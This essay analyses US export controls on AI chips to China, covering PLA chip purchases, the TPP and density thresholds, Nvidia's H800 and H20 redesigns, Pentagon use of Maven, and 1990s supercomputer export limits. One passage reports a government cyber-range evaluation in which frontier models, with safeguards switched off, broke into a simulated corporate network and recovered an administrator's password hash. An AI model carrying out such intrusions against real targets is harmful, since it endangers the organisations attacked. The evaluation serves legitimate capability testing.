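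A developer with fewer chips can train for longer, but only up to a point. Epoch AI argues that because chips and methods keep improving, a developer who commits to a very long run ends up with an outdated model and would have done better to start later. Keeping up also takes more computing each year. Epoch AI finds that the computing used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. OpenAI reportedly trained GPT-4, the leading model of 2023, on about 25,000 A100s for 90 to 100 days. By December 2025, a single Microsoft data centre could do 23 runs of that size every month, according to Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*.

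China's largest sites have far less computing capacity than the largest American one. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* includes a November 2026 estimate that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7 per cent of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world. Epoch had already estimated that an earlier record-holder had the equivalent of about 700,000 H100s. If Colossus 2 is at least that large, Horinger has the equivalent of 50,000 H100s or more, and the run that takes 200,000 chips three months would occupy the whole site for up to a year. Chinese chips could therefore probably produce a model of that size, but later, and with no capacity left at that site for experiments or users.

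### "A few dozen second-hand GPUs"

Nvidia has responded to the procurement records mainly by pointing to the small number of chips involved. In The Wire China's *How the PLA Has Tried to Get Around Chip Export Controls*, a spokesperson called it "silly" to suggest that the PLA relied on "a few dozen second-hand GPUs". Tom's Hardware's *Chinese military has been acquiring Nvidia chips even post Washington export controls* reports that another spokesman, John Rizzo, said advanced AI systems usually use at least 100,000 chips.

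Nvidia is plainly right if "matter" means "train a frontier model", but hardly any of the PLA's known requests have that aim. Most resemble the tender that NDTV's *Explained* (2025) describes, in which the PLA Air Force Medical University wanted eight H200s for a language-model platform to support medical AI and biosurveillance research. Eight chips are enough for much of that work, and for the weapons and cyber projects that Michael Deng of Bloomberg Economics had in mind. A few dozen could supply several such laboratories.

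Small purchases of chips are very hard to stop, and stopping them would achieve little. If eight chips can adapt a model in a day and a half, then eight older chips that a university bought legally in 2021 can do it in less than a week. So can a rack of Huawei chips. Deng told Bloomberg that such work would run "significantly faster" on H200s than on Chinese chips. That would let a laboratory try more ideas in a year, but I expect this modest advantage to matter less than good engineers and good data.

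Nvidia's stronger argument is therefore that China has enough domestic chips for all its military applications, "with millions to spare". Bresnick writes in his Perry World House article that Huawei will reportedly make only 750,000 of its newest AI chips in 2026, which is hard to reconcile with "millions". But 750,000 is ample for a military that wants dozens or even thousands, provided that the government gives it priority. A shortage would then fall mainly on civilian companies.

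The argument that the PLA needs only a small number of chips does not justify large sales to those companies. Opponents of H200 sales could cite Rizzo's figure, which implies that a Chinese developer with 100,000 good chips could build an advanced AI system that the PLA could then adapt on one server.

### What an army at war uses

Project Maven has grown into the Maven Smart System, which the American software company Palantir builds. It takes in satellite images, drone video, radar and intercepted signals, marks possible targets, and suggests a weapon for each. According to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system*, about 20 people in one army corps reportedly used it to match the output of a 2,000-person targeting cell.

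The 2026 war with Iran was Maven's largest test. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said that American forces used Maven to strike 13,000 targets in 38 days and that its AI agents processed 894 million tokens a day, DefenseScoop reported. He called computing power "a bottleneck". How much of the bombing depended on AI is less certain. In his statement to a congressional committee (Stanley, 2026, *Written Statement for the Record*), he credits Maven and a companion data system with cutting targeting times "from days into seconds" in one passage and from weeks to hours in another, and he was arguing for more investment.

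The 894 million tokens are more useful because they allow a rough estimate of the chips involved. A model does about two operations per parameter for each token it reads or writes. If the agents ran on a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B, a day's tokens would take 7 × 10^20 operations, which eight or nine H100s could do at full speed. But chips running a model for users spend most of their time waiting for memory. If they reached a tenth of full speed, the agents would need around 85 H100s. A larger model or heavy demand at peak hours might raise the number into the hundreds.

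Stanley's worry is easier to understand at the scale of the whole department, where he wants to extend tools like Maven to more than three million people. Maven had just over 50,000 users in May 2026, who averaged about 18,000 tokens a day each. At that rate, three million people would need about 5,000 H100s, not counting video analysis, spare capacity, or the separate machines that each level of secrecy requires. Harper (2026) reported in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* that Maven had passed 100,000 users by September.

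The Pentagon's building plans suggest it will need even more chips. Stanley's statement describes three tiers of computing centre. The smallest, of up to 1 megawatt each, will travel with troops and analyse drone footage, sensor data and signals on the spot. Regional centres of 10 megawatts or more will fine-tune models, for example to recognise local equipment or dialects. National centres of 100 megawatts or more will train the largest models on classified data. At 1.5 kilowatts per H100, including cooling and other overhead, centres of 1, 10 and 100 megawatts could run roughly 700, 7,000 and 70,000 chips. An eight-chip server can handle one of a regional centre's fine-tuning jobs, but the centre will run many at once.

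Analysts disagree about whether the PLA would need American chips to copy this. Bresnick lists fusing data from sensors, running language models and supporting commanders' decisions among the tasks that require advanced computing. CSET's study of PLA requests, by Probasco and colleagues, includes examples of such systems, including one to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Jason Hsu of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, argues in *Trump's H200 Chip Shift Exposes the Real Battleground in the AI Race* that a finished model can run on less advanced chips if there are enough of them. He also argues that electricity, data centres and the ability to work AI into real operations now limit China more than any one processor does.

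Hsu has the stronger argument about running models, known as inference. Chinese factories can produce the equivalent of a few thousand H100s, and Chinese officials seem to agree. Bresnick himself cites reports that they have told domestic AI laboratories to use Chinese chips for inference, while considering whether to allow H200s for advanced research and development.

### Why training a frontier model counts as military

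The strongest recent evidence that frontier training matters to armies comes from tests of cyberattacks. With a security firm's help, AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated network of a company that does sensitive research. The network had up-to-date defences and, unlike those in AISI's earlier tests, no planted way in. The AI models started on a machine connected to the network, without login credentials, and had to recover the password hash (a scrambled form of the password) of the administrator who controlled the research section.

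Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra solved the simulation in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed. The two models devised new techniques to solve it. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours, used 73 million tokens and cost $168, according to Help Net Security.

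This was an easier target than a real company or ministry. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. Nobody was watching the network or responding to alarms, and a setup error let the models reach internal systems that they should have had to break into first. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre said the result did not prove that AI could reliably compromise any well-defended organisation.

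The attack took little computing, which matters for chip policy. Northwestern Polytechnical paid roughly $1.60 an hour to rent an H200. At that price, $168 buys about 105 chip-hours, or seven chips for the length of the run. OpenAI's hardware and prices are different, but the attack surely needed closer to ten chips than ten thousand. A military hacking unit could afford that many times over. But it couldn't build the model, and with GPT-5.6 Sol it would have made no progress in this test.

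Using more computing power during an attack can partly make up for a weaker model. When AISI tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on easier networks in April 2026, its performance was still improving as it approached the limit of 100 million tokens. But the difference between Sol, which always failed, and the Astra models, which always succeeded, came from OpenAI's development work.

Stanley told Congress that his Pentagon office should use commercial AI rather than compete with it, and the Pentagon has agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI and Google, to put their AI on classified networks. If the American military gets its best models from companies, it is reasonable to expect the PLA to do the same, and to treat the chips that train Chinese companies' models as having military value.

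The value may be short-lived, though, because capabilities spread. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported that the best open-weight model for cyber tasks, GLM-5.3, trailed the best closed models by six or seven months. Its developer, Zhipu (known internationally as Z.ai), reportedly trains on Huawei chips. If it trained GLM-5.3 that way too, the leading open model for cyber tasks depended little on Nvidia chips.

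AISI found a gap of four to seven months for two earlier Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. It warned that this did not predict whether open models would make the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had since made. But it thinks open-weight models may reach abilities similar to the Astra models' in 2027, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves Britain's toughest cyber test*.

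Once that happens, a PLA unit will be able to download such a model and run it on a handful of Chinese chips. Keeping advanced chips from Chinese developers could delay this, which would help if defenders used the time to fix the vulnerabilities that such a model would find.

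## Measuring what a chip can do

Only a small share of the chips that American companies sell could help train a frontier model. BIS has to identify those chips with numerical limits, a problem American officials also faced with supercomputers in the 1990s. BIS has based its limits for AI chips mainly on arithmetic speed, and Nvidia has twice redesigned its products to get under them.

### How BIS measures speed

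The main measure is total processing performance (TPP). In its 2022 rule, BIS multiplied a chip's operations per second, in trillions, by the length in bits of the numbers involved. Companies complained that there were several ways to count the operations, so in 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security published a formula:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-accumulate steps, in trillions, that the chip can do each second at its theoretical peak. In each step, the chip multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a running total. The formula multiplies MacTOPS by 2 because chipmakers count the multiplication and the addition as separate operations. Twice the MacTOPS is therefore usually the speed printed on the data sheet, and the exporter only has to multiply that speed by the bit length.

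Including the bit length keeps the result from depending on which speed the maker advertises. Halving the bit length usually doubles the speed, so the product of the two stays the same. When the product varies, BIS uses the highest value.

Nvidia's H200 has a TPP of 15,832. Nvidia lists its speed as 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations a second, but that figure assumes sparsity, meaning that at least two of every four neighbouring numbers are zeros, which the chip can skip. BIS counts only dense arithmetic, with no skipping, so the figure is halved to 1,979 trillion and then multiplied by 8 bits. Nvidia's 16-bit figure, 1,979 trillion with sparsity, is also halved, and multiplying by 16 gives the same TPP. At 64 bits the chip does 67 trillion operations a second, which would give only 4,288, and BIS uses the highest result.

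The BIS formula for TPP adds up every processing unit on the chip, and it is easy to leave some out. TechRadar's *Huawei Ascend 950 vs Nvidia H200 vs AMD MI300 Instinct* gives the H200's 16-bit speed as 241 trillion operations a second, apparently counting its general-purpose units but not the specialised ones that do most AI arithmetic. That number would give a TPP of about 3,900, a quarter of the true value.

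The same calculation works for other chips. Nvidia's H100 data sheet lists the same 3,958 trillion, so the H100 has the same TPP. Nvidia rates the older A100 at 624 trillion dense 8-bit operations a second, for a TPP of 4,992. Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s China-Compliant H20 GPU Has 41% Fewer Cores & 28% Lower Performance* gives 296 trillion for the H20, for a TPP of 2,368. AMD rates the MI325X at about 2,615 trillion, for a TPP of roughly 20,900.

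Huawei's Ascend 910C is harder to rate, because outsiders have mostly had to estimate its speed. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force* gives 780 trillion 16-bit operations a second, or a TPP of 12,480. TrendForce, a market research firm, cites an analyst's estimate of 800 trillion, or 12,800. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (Zuo, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a paper by Huawei engineers, reports how fast the chip runs a model, both per chip and per trillion operations of computing power. Dividing the first figure by the second gives about 1,500 trillion 8-bit operations a second, or a TPP of 12,000. The paper calls the chip "Ascend 910", but the chip it describes has the 910C's two-part design. The same division on the paper's H100 figures gives about 1,980 trillion, which agrees with Nvidia's halved number, so the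 method seems sound.

| Chip | Dense 8-bit operations a second (trillions) | TPP | TPP as a share of the H200's | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Links to other chips, both directions (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 624 | 4,992 | 0.32 | 2,039 | 600 |
| Nvidia A800 | 624 | 4,992 | 0.32 | 2,039 | 400 |
| Nvidia H100 | 1,979 | 15,832 | 1.00 | 3,350 | 900 |
| Nvidia H800 | 1,979 | 15,832 | 1.00 | 3,350 | 400 |
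| Nvidia H200 | 1,979 | 15,832 | 1.00 | 4,800 | 900 |
| Nvidia H20 | 296 | 2,368 | 0.15 | 4,000 | 900 |
| AMD MI325X | 2,615 | 20,900 | 1.32 | 6,000 | about 900 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 1,500 to 1,600 | 12,000 to 12,800 | about 0.8 | 3,200 | 700 |

(The A100 and A800 rows are for the versions with 80 gigabytes of memory.)

In *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) call the H200 marginally more powerful than Huawei's Ascend 910C. This understates the gap, since the H200 has roughly 25% more total processing performance (TPP) and 50% more memory bandwidth.

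### What limits training and what limits inference

A chip running a model of 70 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, has to fetch all 70 gigabytes from memory and do about 140 billion operations for every token it generates. An H100 takes 21 milliseconds to fetch the parameters and 0.07 milliseconds to do the arithmetic, while an H20 takes 17.5 milliseconds and about 0.5 milliseconds. Both chips spend nearly all their time waiting for memory, so the H20 generates tokens about 19 per cent faster than the H100, although it has less than a sixth of the TPP. This is close to the estimate by SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, that the H20 runs language models more than 20 per cent faster than the H100.

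An operator can use the idle arithmetic units by serving several users at once, because the chip can read the parameters once and produce the next token for all of them. On these figures, an H20's arithmetic units are fully used at about 37 users and an H100's at nearly 300. But each conversation also takes up memory. Once the model is loaded, the H100 has only 10 gigabytes left and the H20 has 26, so on a single chip the H20 probably keeps its lead. Large operators spread a model over many chips to make room for more users, and the H100's faster arithmetic helps more as the number of users grows.

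The H20 also loses its lead over the H100 when a model is reading text rather than generating it. A chip given a long document can process many tokens for each read from memory, so its speed is limited by arithmetic. Reading 100,000 tokens with the same model takes 1.4 × 10^16 operations, or about 7 seconds on an H100 and 47 seconds on an H20, with both running at full speed. Military systems that sift through intercepted messages or reports read far more than they write, so the H20 would suit them less well than its reputation for inference suggests.

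Training is more like reading than writing, because the chip works through large batches of text and the arithmetic usually takes longest. Zuo and colleagues also say this of training in general. TPP is therefore a reasonable first measure for training. By that measure, matching the roughly 16,000 H100s that Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B would take about 107,000 H20s, and the H20's fast memory would help little.

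Interconnect bandwidth matters for every frontier training run, and now for much inference as well. DeepSeek, for example, served its 671-billion-parameter R1 model using groups of 32 H800 chips to read prompts and groups of 144 to write responses.

### Slower links: the A800 and H800

The 2022 rule set two limits, and a chip needed a licence only if it reached both. One was a speed of 4,800 on the measure now called TPP. The other was a total transfer rate of 600 GB/s, counting all data moving into and out of the chip except traffic to and from its memory. The Bureau of Industry and Security presumably chose these limits to cover the A100, whose TPP is 4 per cent over the limit and whose links to other chips run at exactly 600 GB/s.

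For the A800, Nvidia slowed the links between chips without reducing arithmetic speed. Guru3D, a hardware news site, gives the A800's link speed as 400 GB/s. The H800 was an H100 with its links also cut to 400 GB/s. Including the 128 GB/s that a chip of this type can exchange with the rest of its server, the H800's total was 528 GB/s, so Nvidia could sell it to China without a licence even though its TPP was more than three times the limit. Nvidia also reduced the H800's speed on 64-bit numbers, which matters for simulating weapons but hardly at all for training language models.

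The link limit was reasonable, since slow links delay training. But it mostly affected the fast connections between the eight chips inside one server, and didn't change the slowest part of the system, the ordinary data-centre network between servers. H800s in the same server could exchange data at 200 GB/s each way, compared with 450 GB/s for H100s. Between servers, DeepSeek's H800s used 400-gigabit connections, which carry 50 GB/s each way.

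Suppose an H100 spends 10 per cent of a training run waiting for data from other chips in its server. The true share depends on the model and how developers divide it up. With links at 400 GB/s instead of 900, that waiting would take 2.25 times as long, and the whole run would take about 12 per cent longer. Developers can tolerate that delay and can often recover some of it. According to Del Sozzo and colleagues, DeepSeek reportedly trained on a few thousand H800s and made up for the slower links by dividing the work between chips more cleverly.

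BIS came to much the same conclusion in its 2023 rule. It wrote that chips outside the original limits could be nearly as good for training AI models as those it had controlled, and it dropped the link test.

### Density and the H20

The 2023 rule replaced the link test with performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. BIS counts only the area of logic circuits made with non-planar transistors, the three-dimensional kind in modern chips, so a manufacturer can't lower the figure by attaching a large piece of cheap silicon made with older, flat transistors. The H200 has an area of 814 square millimetres, so its density is 19.4.

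These were the new limits for chips designed or marketed for data centres:

- **Upper tier:** a TPP of 4,800 or more; or a TPP of 1,600 or more with a density of 5.92 or more.
- **Lower tier:** a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 with a density from 1.6 up to 5.92; or a TPP of 1,600 or more with a density from 3.2 up to 5.92.

Exporters needed a licence to send upper-tier chips to China, with a presumption of denial. They could send lower-tier chips without a licence after notifying BIS, which had 25 days to object. This exception did not cover military users. BIS also exempted chips for other uses, such as graphics cards for games, if their TPP was below 4,800.

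The density test catches chips that have been split up to avoid the TPP limit. If Nvidia cut the H100's design into four separate chips, each would have a TPP of about 3,960, below a limit of 4,800, and a buyer could combine the four in a server. But each chip would still have a density of 19.4, because its area would shrink along with its speed, so it would fall in the upper tier. To get a low density, a manufacturer has to use a lot of advanced silicon for little computing power, which is expensive.

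Nvidia did this with the H20. According to TweakTown's *NVIDIA's tweaked H20 AI GPU enters mass production in Q2 2024* (2024), the chip uses the same piece of silicon as the H100 and has a density of 2.9. Its TPP of 2,368 is just below the 2,400 at which the first lower-tier test begins, and its density is below the second test's minimum of 3.2. If its TPP had been 1.4 per cent higher, the H20 would have needed at least a notification.

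Nvidia designed the H20 to be strong on measures that the new rule did not limit. Its memory bandwidth is 4,000 GB/s, about a fifth more than the H100's, and Nvidia raised its link speed back to 900 GB/s once the link test was gone. BIS began restricting exports of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory that advanced AI chips need, in 2024, but Del Sozzo and colleagues point out that this control does not apply to memory already packaged with a processor. A Chinese company could therefore buy fast memory inside an H20 when it might not have been allowed to buy the same memory separately.

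### Why the H20 divided experts

People who thought of AI chips mainly as training equipment considered the H20 weak. An H100 is 6.7 times as fast, so matching 16,000 H100s would take about 107,000 H20s, along with far more servers and networking. In July 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick described the H20 as only Nvidia's fourth-best chip.

Others focused on inference. Later that month, 20 former officials and policy analysts, including the former deputy national security adviser Matt Pottinger, urged Lutnick to keep the H20 out of China, largely because it could run finished models better than the H100. Training and inference were also becoming harder to separate. Reinforcement learning had become an important part of building the best models, and it requires a model to write out many attempts, which is inference. A developer could use H20s to generate the attempts and H100s or Ascend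 chips to adjust the model.

The Trump administration's licence requirement of April 2025 followed the second way of thinking. The government notified Nvidia directly instead of publishing new limits. Nvidia told investors that the requirement covered the H20 and any other chip that matched its memory bandwidth, its interconnect bandwidth, or a combination of the two. The requirement did not use TPP. Three months later the administration agreed to grant the licences. BIS first added memory bandwidth to its published limits for whole chips in January 2026.

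According to Nvidia, the government's stated worry was that H20 chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. The H20 is poorly suited to traditional simulation, which typically uses 64-bit numbers. Wccftech lists its 64-bit speed as 1 trillion operations a second, compared with 34 trillion for the H200's general-purpose units and about 10 trillion for an A100. An institute modeling hypersonic missiles would do better with the A100s that universities can already rent. The stated worry makes more sense if "supercomputer" includes large AI clusters.

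For running AI models, the case against selling the H20 was stronger, but it depends on what else the buyer can get. The Ascend 910C has 80 per cent of the H20's memory bandwidth and about five times its TPP, so a PLA unit that can get 910Cs has little reason to want an H20, apart from Nvidia's software. If Huawei can't make enough 910Cs, each H20 adds about a quarter more text-generation speed than another 910C would, and frees the Huawei chips for work that needs their greater processing power.

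This kind of mismatch is likely to become more common, because chips' arithmetic is improving much faster than their memory. Del Sozzo and colleagues find that the 16-bit speed of Nvidia's data-centre chips has doubled about every 1.4 years, while their memory bandwidth has doubled about every 3.3 years. At those rates, arithmetic speed grows about 11-fold in five years and memory bandwidth less than 3-fold. As this gap widens, TPP becomes a worse guide to how quickly a chip can generate text.

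### Software, number formats, clusters and reliability

TPP measures a chip's theoretical peak performance, and how close the chip gets to it depends heavily on software. AMD's MI325X has about a third more TPP than the H200 and a quarter more memory bandwidth, yet it only matched the H200 in the fine-tuning contest described earlier. Del Sozzo and colleagues attribute much of Nvidia's success to CUDA, the programming tools that most AI developers use with its chips. They consider CUDA ahead of AMD's and Intel's equivalents in efficiency and outside support.

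CSET put the fastest version of Huawei's first Ascend 910 at 320 trillion 16-bit operations a second, or a TPP of 5,120, roughly level with the A100. A limit based on TPP therefore treats the two chips as equals. But the PLA's purchase records from 2020 showed no orders for high-end Chinese AI chips, which suggests its buyers saw a difference, though price and availability may explain part of this.

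Good software can also make up for weaker hardware. Zuo and colleagues tuned DeepSeek's R1 model to Huawei's chips and compared the results with published figures for H100s running the open-source program SGLang. The Huawei chip has about 76 per cent of the H100's peak speed, but it read and wrote text at about 90 per cent of the H100's rate. Huawei's engineers had an incentive to make their chip look good. They also put a lot of work into a single model, so a laboratory that changes models every few months might not get the same results.

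The BIS formula counts 8-bit integers and 8-bit floating-point numbers equally, but floating-point numbers are much safer for training. An 8-bit integer can take 256 evenly spaced values. An 8-bit floating-point number spaces its values unevenly, with most of them close to zero, so it can represent both very small and fairly large quantities. This range matters in training because the corrections vary widely in size.

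The Ascend 910C can handle 8-bit integers but has no built-in support for 8-bit floating-point numbers. That hardly matters for running a finished model. Zuo and colleagues converted R1 to integers and found that it scored about as well as DeepSeek's own service on 16 benchmarks. On a widely used test of general knowledge, for example, it scored 90.8 against the service's 91.1. In training, a developer who wants to use 8-bit floating-point numbers can do so on an H100 at 1,979 trillion operations a second, but on an Ascend 910C would have to use 16-bit numbers at about 780 trillion. The H100 is 2.5 times as fast for that part of the work, though its TPP is only about 1.3 times as high.

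Huawei's Ascend 950 supports 8-bit floating-point numbers, the format missing from the 910C. TechRadar gives the 950's speed in that format as 1,000 trillion operations a second, which makes its TPP, the American measure, 8,000, about a third lower than the 910C's. But a developer who trains with 8-bit floating-point numbers would find the 950 about 28 per cent faster than the 910C, with faster memory as well.

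BIS's limits also apply to individual chips, while developers buy clusters. Huawei's CloudMatrix384 links 384 Ascend chips so closely that, according to its engineers, bandwidth is less than 3 per cent lower between servers than within them. Each chip can do 780 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so the system can do about 300 quadrillion. Nvidia's rival system, the GB200, has 72 chips that do 2,500 trillion each, or 180 quadrillion in total. Huawei's system therefore does 1.7 times the arithmetic with more than five times as many chips. Tom's Hardware reports that it uses four times the power, which works out at about 2.4 times the electricity for each operation. A company with cheap electricity and a good supply of chips might accept that, and limits on individual chips don't account for the cluster's combined performance.

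The gap between chips also narrows when price is taken into account. Del Sozzo and colleagues calculate that Nvidia's B300, its fastest chip of 2025, has 23.6 times the TPP of an H20 but only 5.2 times as much per dollar, because it costs far more. The per-dollar figure is closer to the real gap for buyers who can keep adding chips until their money runs out, at least until electricity or networking limits them. Compared with the H200, the B300's advantage is about 3.5 times per chip and 2.6 times per dollar.

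Reliability is probably the hardest of these to put on a data sheet. During 54 days of training Llama 3.1 405B on about 16,000 H100s, Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions, or about one every three hours, most of them caused by hardware faults. After each one, the developer has to return to the last saved copy of the model and repeat the work done since. Using more chips leads to more faults, so if H20s failed as often as H100s, the 107,000 H20s needed for the same run would be interrupted about every 28 minutes. The H20's low TPP therefore hurts training by more than the difference in TPP alone, which makes a limit on TPP more effective than it seems.

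The same reasoning applies to Chinese chips, whose failure rates outsiders can't easily check. DeepSeek reportedly tried in 2025 to train a model on Huawei's Ascend chips, could not complete a successful run, and went back to Nvidia chips for training while keeping Huawei's for inference. Unstable chips, slow links between chips and immature software reportedly contributed. One could not have predicted this from TPP, since on paper the 910C has about 80 per cent of an H100's performance.

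In *Part III* of a study of how security features built into chips could support international agreements on AI, Aarne and Petrie (2025) accept that technical thresholds are always imperfect but consider them workable if the parties monitor and renegotiate them. The American experience mostly supports this view. The 2022 limits lasted a year before BIS had to replace them. The 2023 limits reduced the training power of the chips that Nvidia could sell to China without a licence, from a TPP of 15,832 to 2,368, but barely affected their inference performance.

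## How the United States chose which supercomputers to control

In the 1990s, supercomputers were useful for designing weapons, and ordinary computers were catching up with them. The United States had to set a performance threshold above which exporting a computer required a licence. The researchers who advised on that threshold published their method and most of their figures. An earlier Pentagon report had covered the broader question of which technology exports were worth controlling at all.

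### Know-how and revolutionary gains

J. Fred Bucy, an executive at the chipmaker Texas Instruments, led the task force that wrote the Defense Science Board's *An Analysis of Export Control of U.S. Technology* (1976). Its four subcommittees studied airframes, jet engines, instruments and solid-state devices, and all four concluded that "design and manufacturing know-how" mattered far more than finished products. A country that learns how to make a product, rather than just buying it, can go on to make better ones, and nobody can take the knowledge back.

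The task force ranked 17 ways of transferring technology. Turnkey factories, which the seller hands over ready to run, and licences that included extensive teaching were at the top. Product sales without maintenance and operating data were near the bottom, just above sales brochures and trade exhibits. Buyers could rarely work out current manufacturing methods by taking a product apart.

The Defense Science Board task force's other main recommendation was that officials refuse an export that would be "a revolutionary advance to the receiving nation", though they could approve one that brought only a gradual gain. Because the test was how much the buyer would gain, officials could refuse to export a technology that was routine in the United States. The task force warned that transferring many years of gradual improvements at once could have much the same effect as a revolutionary advance.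 If both countries were on the same gradual path, officials were to compare the buyer's immediate gain with what it would soon achieve anyway.

This advice supports arguments both for and against controlling AI chips. The task force wanted to free most products from control so that officials could concentrate on know-how, and selling a chip doesn't teach the buyer to make one. But it also wanted officials to judge a product by what it enables the user to do, and to give little weight to the buyer's stated purpose. It noted that computers were so versatile that inspections might not detect military use.

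### A floor and a ceiling

In 1991 the United States and Japan, the main makers of supercomputers, agreed to apply special safeguards to exports of any computer rated at 195 Mtops (millions of theoretical operations per second) or more. The Mtops formula combined a computer's speed at different kinds of arithmetic with the length of the numbers, much as today's TPP does. Fixed limits of this kind quickly became outdated. A subpanel already called them obsolete in an appendix to the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991), and desktop workstations soon counted as supercomputers. The US government raised the limit to 1,500 Mtops in February 1994.

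The Commerce and Defense Departments then commissioned a study from Stanford's Center for International Security and Arms Control (CISAC). *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995) started from three premises: some important military problems require powerful computers, some hostile countries are able to work on those problems, and the computers have features that make control possible. There is no reason for a limit if either of the first two is false, and no way to enforce one if the third is false.

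The researchers first looked for the lowest performance that officials could still control. This floor was the performance of the faster of two machines, the best computer that a country of concern could get without Western suppliers and the best Western computer that had become impossible to track. The National University of Defence Technology, which much later ordered the 474-server cluster, built China's Galaxy-II. That computer passed state testing in 1992 and could do about 400 million operations a second, but American workstations were already much faster.

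Silicon Graphics, for example, had sold thousands of its Challenge machines, many of them through dealers. A two-processor version of its PowerChallenge cost $128,000 in 1994, and the owner could add processor boards later without telling the company. The full 18-processor version cost $1.2 million. To judge whether a computer could be controlled, Goodman and colleagues considered its size, age, price and ease of upgrading, how many were in use, and whether dealers sold it. They assumed that a popular model became uncontrollable about two years after it first shipped, when owners began reselling it. That put the floor at 4,000 to 5,000 Mtops in mid-1995. They expected it to reach about 7,500 by late 1996 or 1997 and to pass 16,000 before the end of the decade.

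The ceiling came from military uses. The researchers went through data on about 700 Defense Department applications and interviewed some of the engineers. They asked for the least powerful computer that would do the job, because people usually buy the best machine they can afford. The two figures could be very different:

| Use | Computer in use or planned (Mtops) | Least that would do (Mtops) |
|---|---|---|
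| Designing a first-generation nuclear weapon | Mechanical calculators | No computer |
| Designing the F-117A stealth aircraft | 189 | 0.8 |
| Designing the F-22 fighter | 958 | Probably 189 |
| Designing a candidate for the next strike aircraft | 4,864 | 3,485 |
| Forecasting weather for a military operation | 10,625 | Over 10,000 |
| Processing sound from a new towed sonar array | Still in development | At least 120,000 |

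Export limits could not hinder the first three uses, and a country that wanted a stealth aircraft would have had more trouble with the composite materials than with the computing. The limits could not hinder codebreaking either, because a codebreaker can divide the possible keys among many cheap computers.

Above the floor, the researchers found one group of uses that started at about 7,000 Mtops, including radar imaging and sonar sensor development, and another that started at about 10,000, including weather forecasting and surveillance drones. Very few uses started between 5,000 and 7,000. A limit of 7,000 would therefore protect almost everything that a limit of 5,000 could, and it would stay enforceable for longer. The general rule was to set the limit just below a cluster of military uses and, if possible, just above a cluster of commercial sales.

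These figures were rough because the researchers had about three months, could interview people about only a small share of the applications, and relied on engineers' partly subjective estimates of the minimum each application needed.

The method can also lead to the conclusion that no limit is defensible. The floor rises every year, while the computing power needed for a particular task stays the same or falls as software improves, so every existing use eventually drops below the floor. A limit can last only if demanding new uses keep appearing and the best computers stay well ahead of the uncontrollable ones. Goodman and colleagues wrote that if no number satisfied all three premises, the government would have to question whether the controls were viable. They recommended checking at least once a year.

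Goodman and Wolcott repeated the exercise with Patrick Homer in 1998 and concluded, in CISAC's *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy*, that the controls were still viable but much weaker. It was becoming hard to find a use that was extremely important, likely to interest a hostile country, and possible only on a computer that officials could control.

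### What the government's auditors criticised

In January 1996 the Clinton administration raised the limit for civilian buyers in countries such as China and Russia to 7,000 Mtops, and the limit for military buyers to 2,000. The number of computer export licences fell from 395 in the 1995 fiscal year to 42 in 1997. Some exporters also broke the new rules, and 17 computers went illegally to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory.

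The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, then examined the study behind the change. *Export Controls* (1998), GAO's report, made two main criticisms. First, the Stanford researchers had no empirical evidence that computers of 4,000 to 5,000 Mtops were uncontrollable. They had not estimated the cost of tracking the machines, and they put the number of units at which tracking becomes difficult anywhere from 200 to several thousand. Second, GAO found that countries such as China could not readily buy computers above 2,000 Mtops from foreign makers without restrictions.

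That last finding weakens the study less than it seems to, because the floor depended on American machines leaking through dealers and second-hand sales. But government agencies could not give the auditors any evidence that countries of concern had secretly upgraded American computers. In 1998 the Bureau of Export Administration, as BIS was then called, said events had confirmed the researchers' prediction that computers of over 2,000 Mtops would be widely available by 1997. The researchers had forecast 7,500, so this was a much easier test. The floor was a plausible judgement by people who knew the industry, but nobody had checked it properly.

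The other, more serious criticism was that the researchers had covered only American uses of powerful computers, although the government had asked them to assess what countries of concern could do with them. Goodman replied that the government did not collect the necessary data. In June 1998, two and a half years after the limits changed, the Energy Department finished a study of nuclear weapons. It concluded that faster computers would help China's programme most, particularly if a treaty banned nuclear tests. GAO found that, apart from nuclear weapons, the government had not identified how particular countries might use such computers or how powerful the computers would have to be.

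Officials did not follow the study consistently either. They could not explain to the auditors why they had set the military limit at 2,000 Mtops when the researchers considered export controls unworkable below 4,000 Mtops.

### Linked computers and the change of measure

Goodman and colleagues mostly left clusters of linked workstations out of their calculation of the floor. They knew that clusters were uncontrollable, but thought them a poor substitute for a supercomputer in many kinds of work. In one test, researchers ran a weather model on up to 16 workstations of about 40 Mtops each, joined by an ordinary office network. The 16 machines had a combined rating of 640 Mtops, against 500 for a single processor of a Cray supercomputer, but took four times as long because each had to keep waiting for results from its neighbours. The researchers calculated that even with links 100 times faster,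 the cluster would reach only half the Cray's speed.

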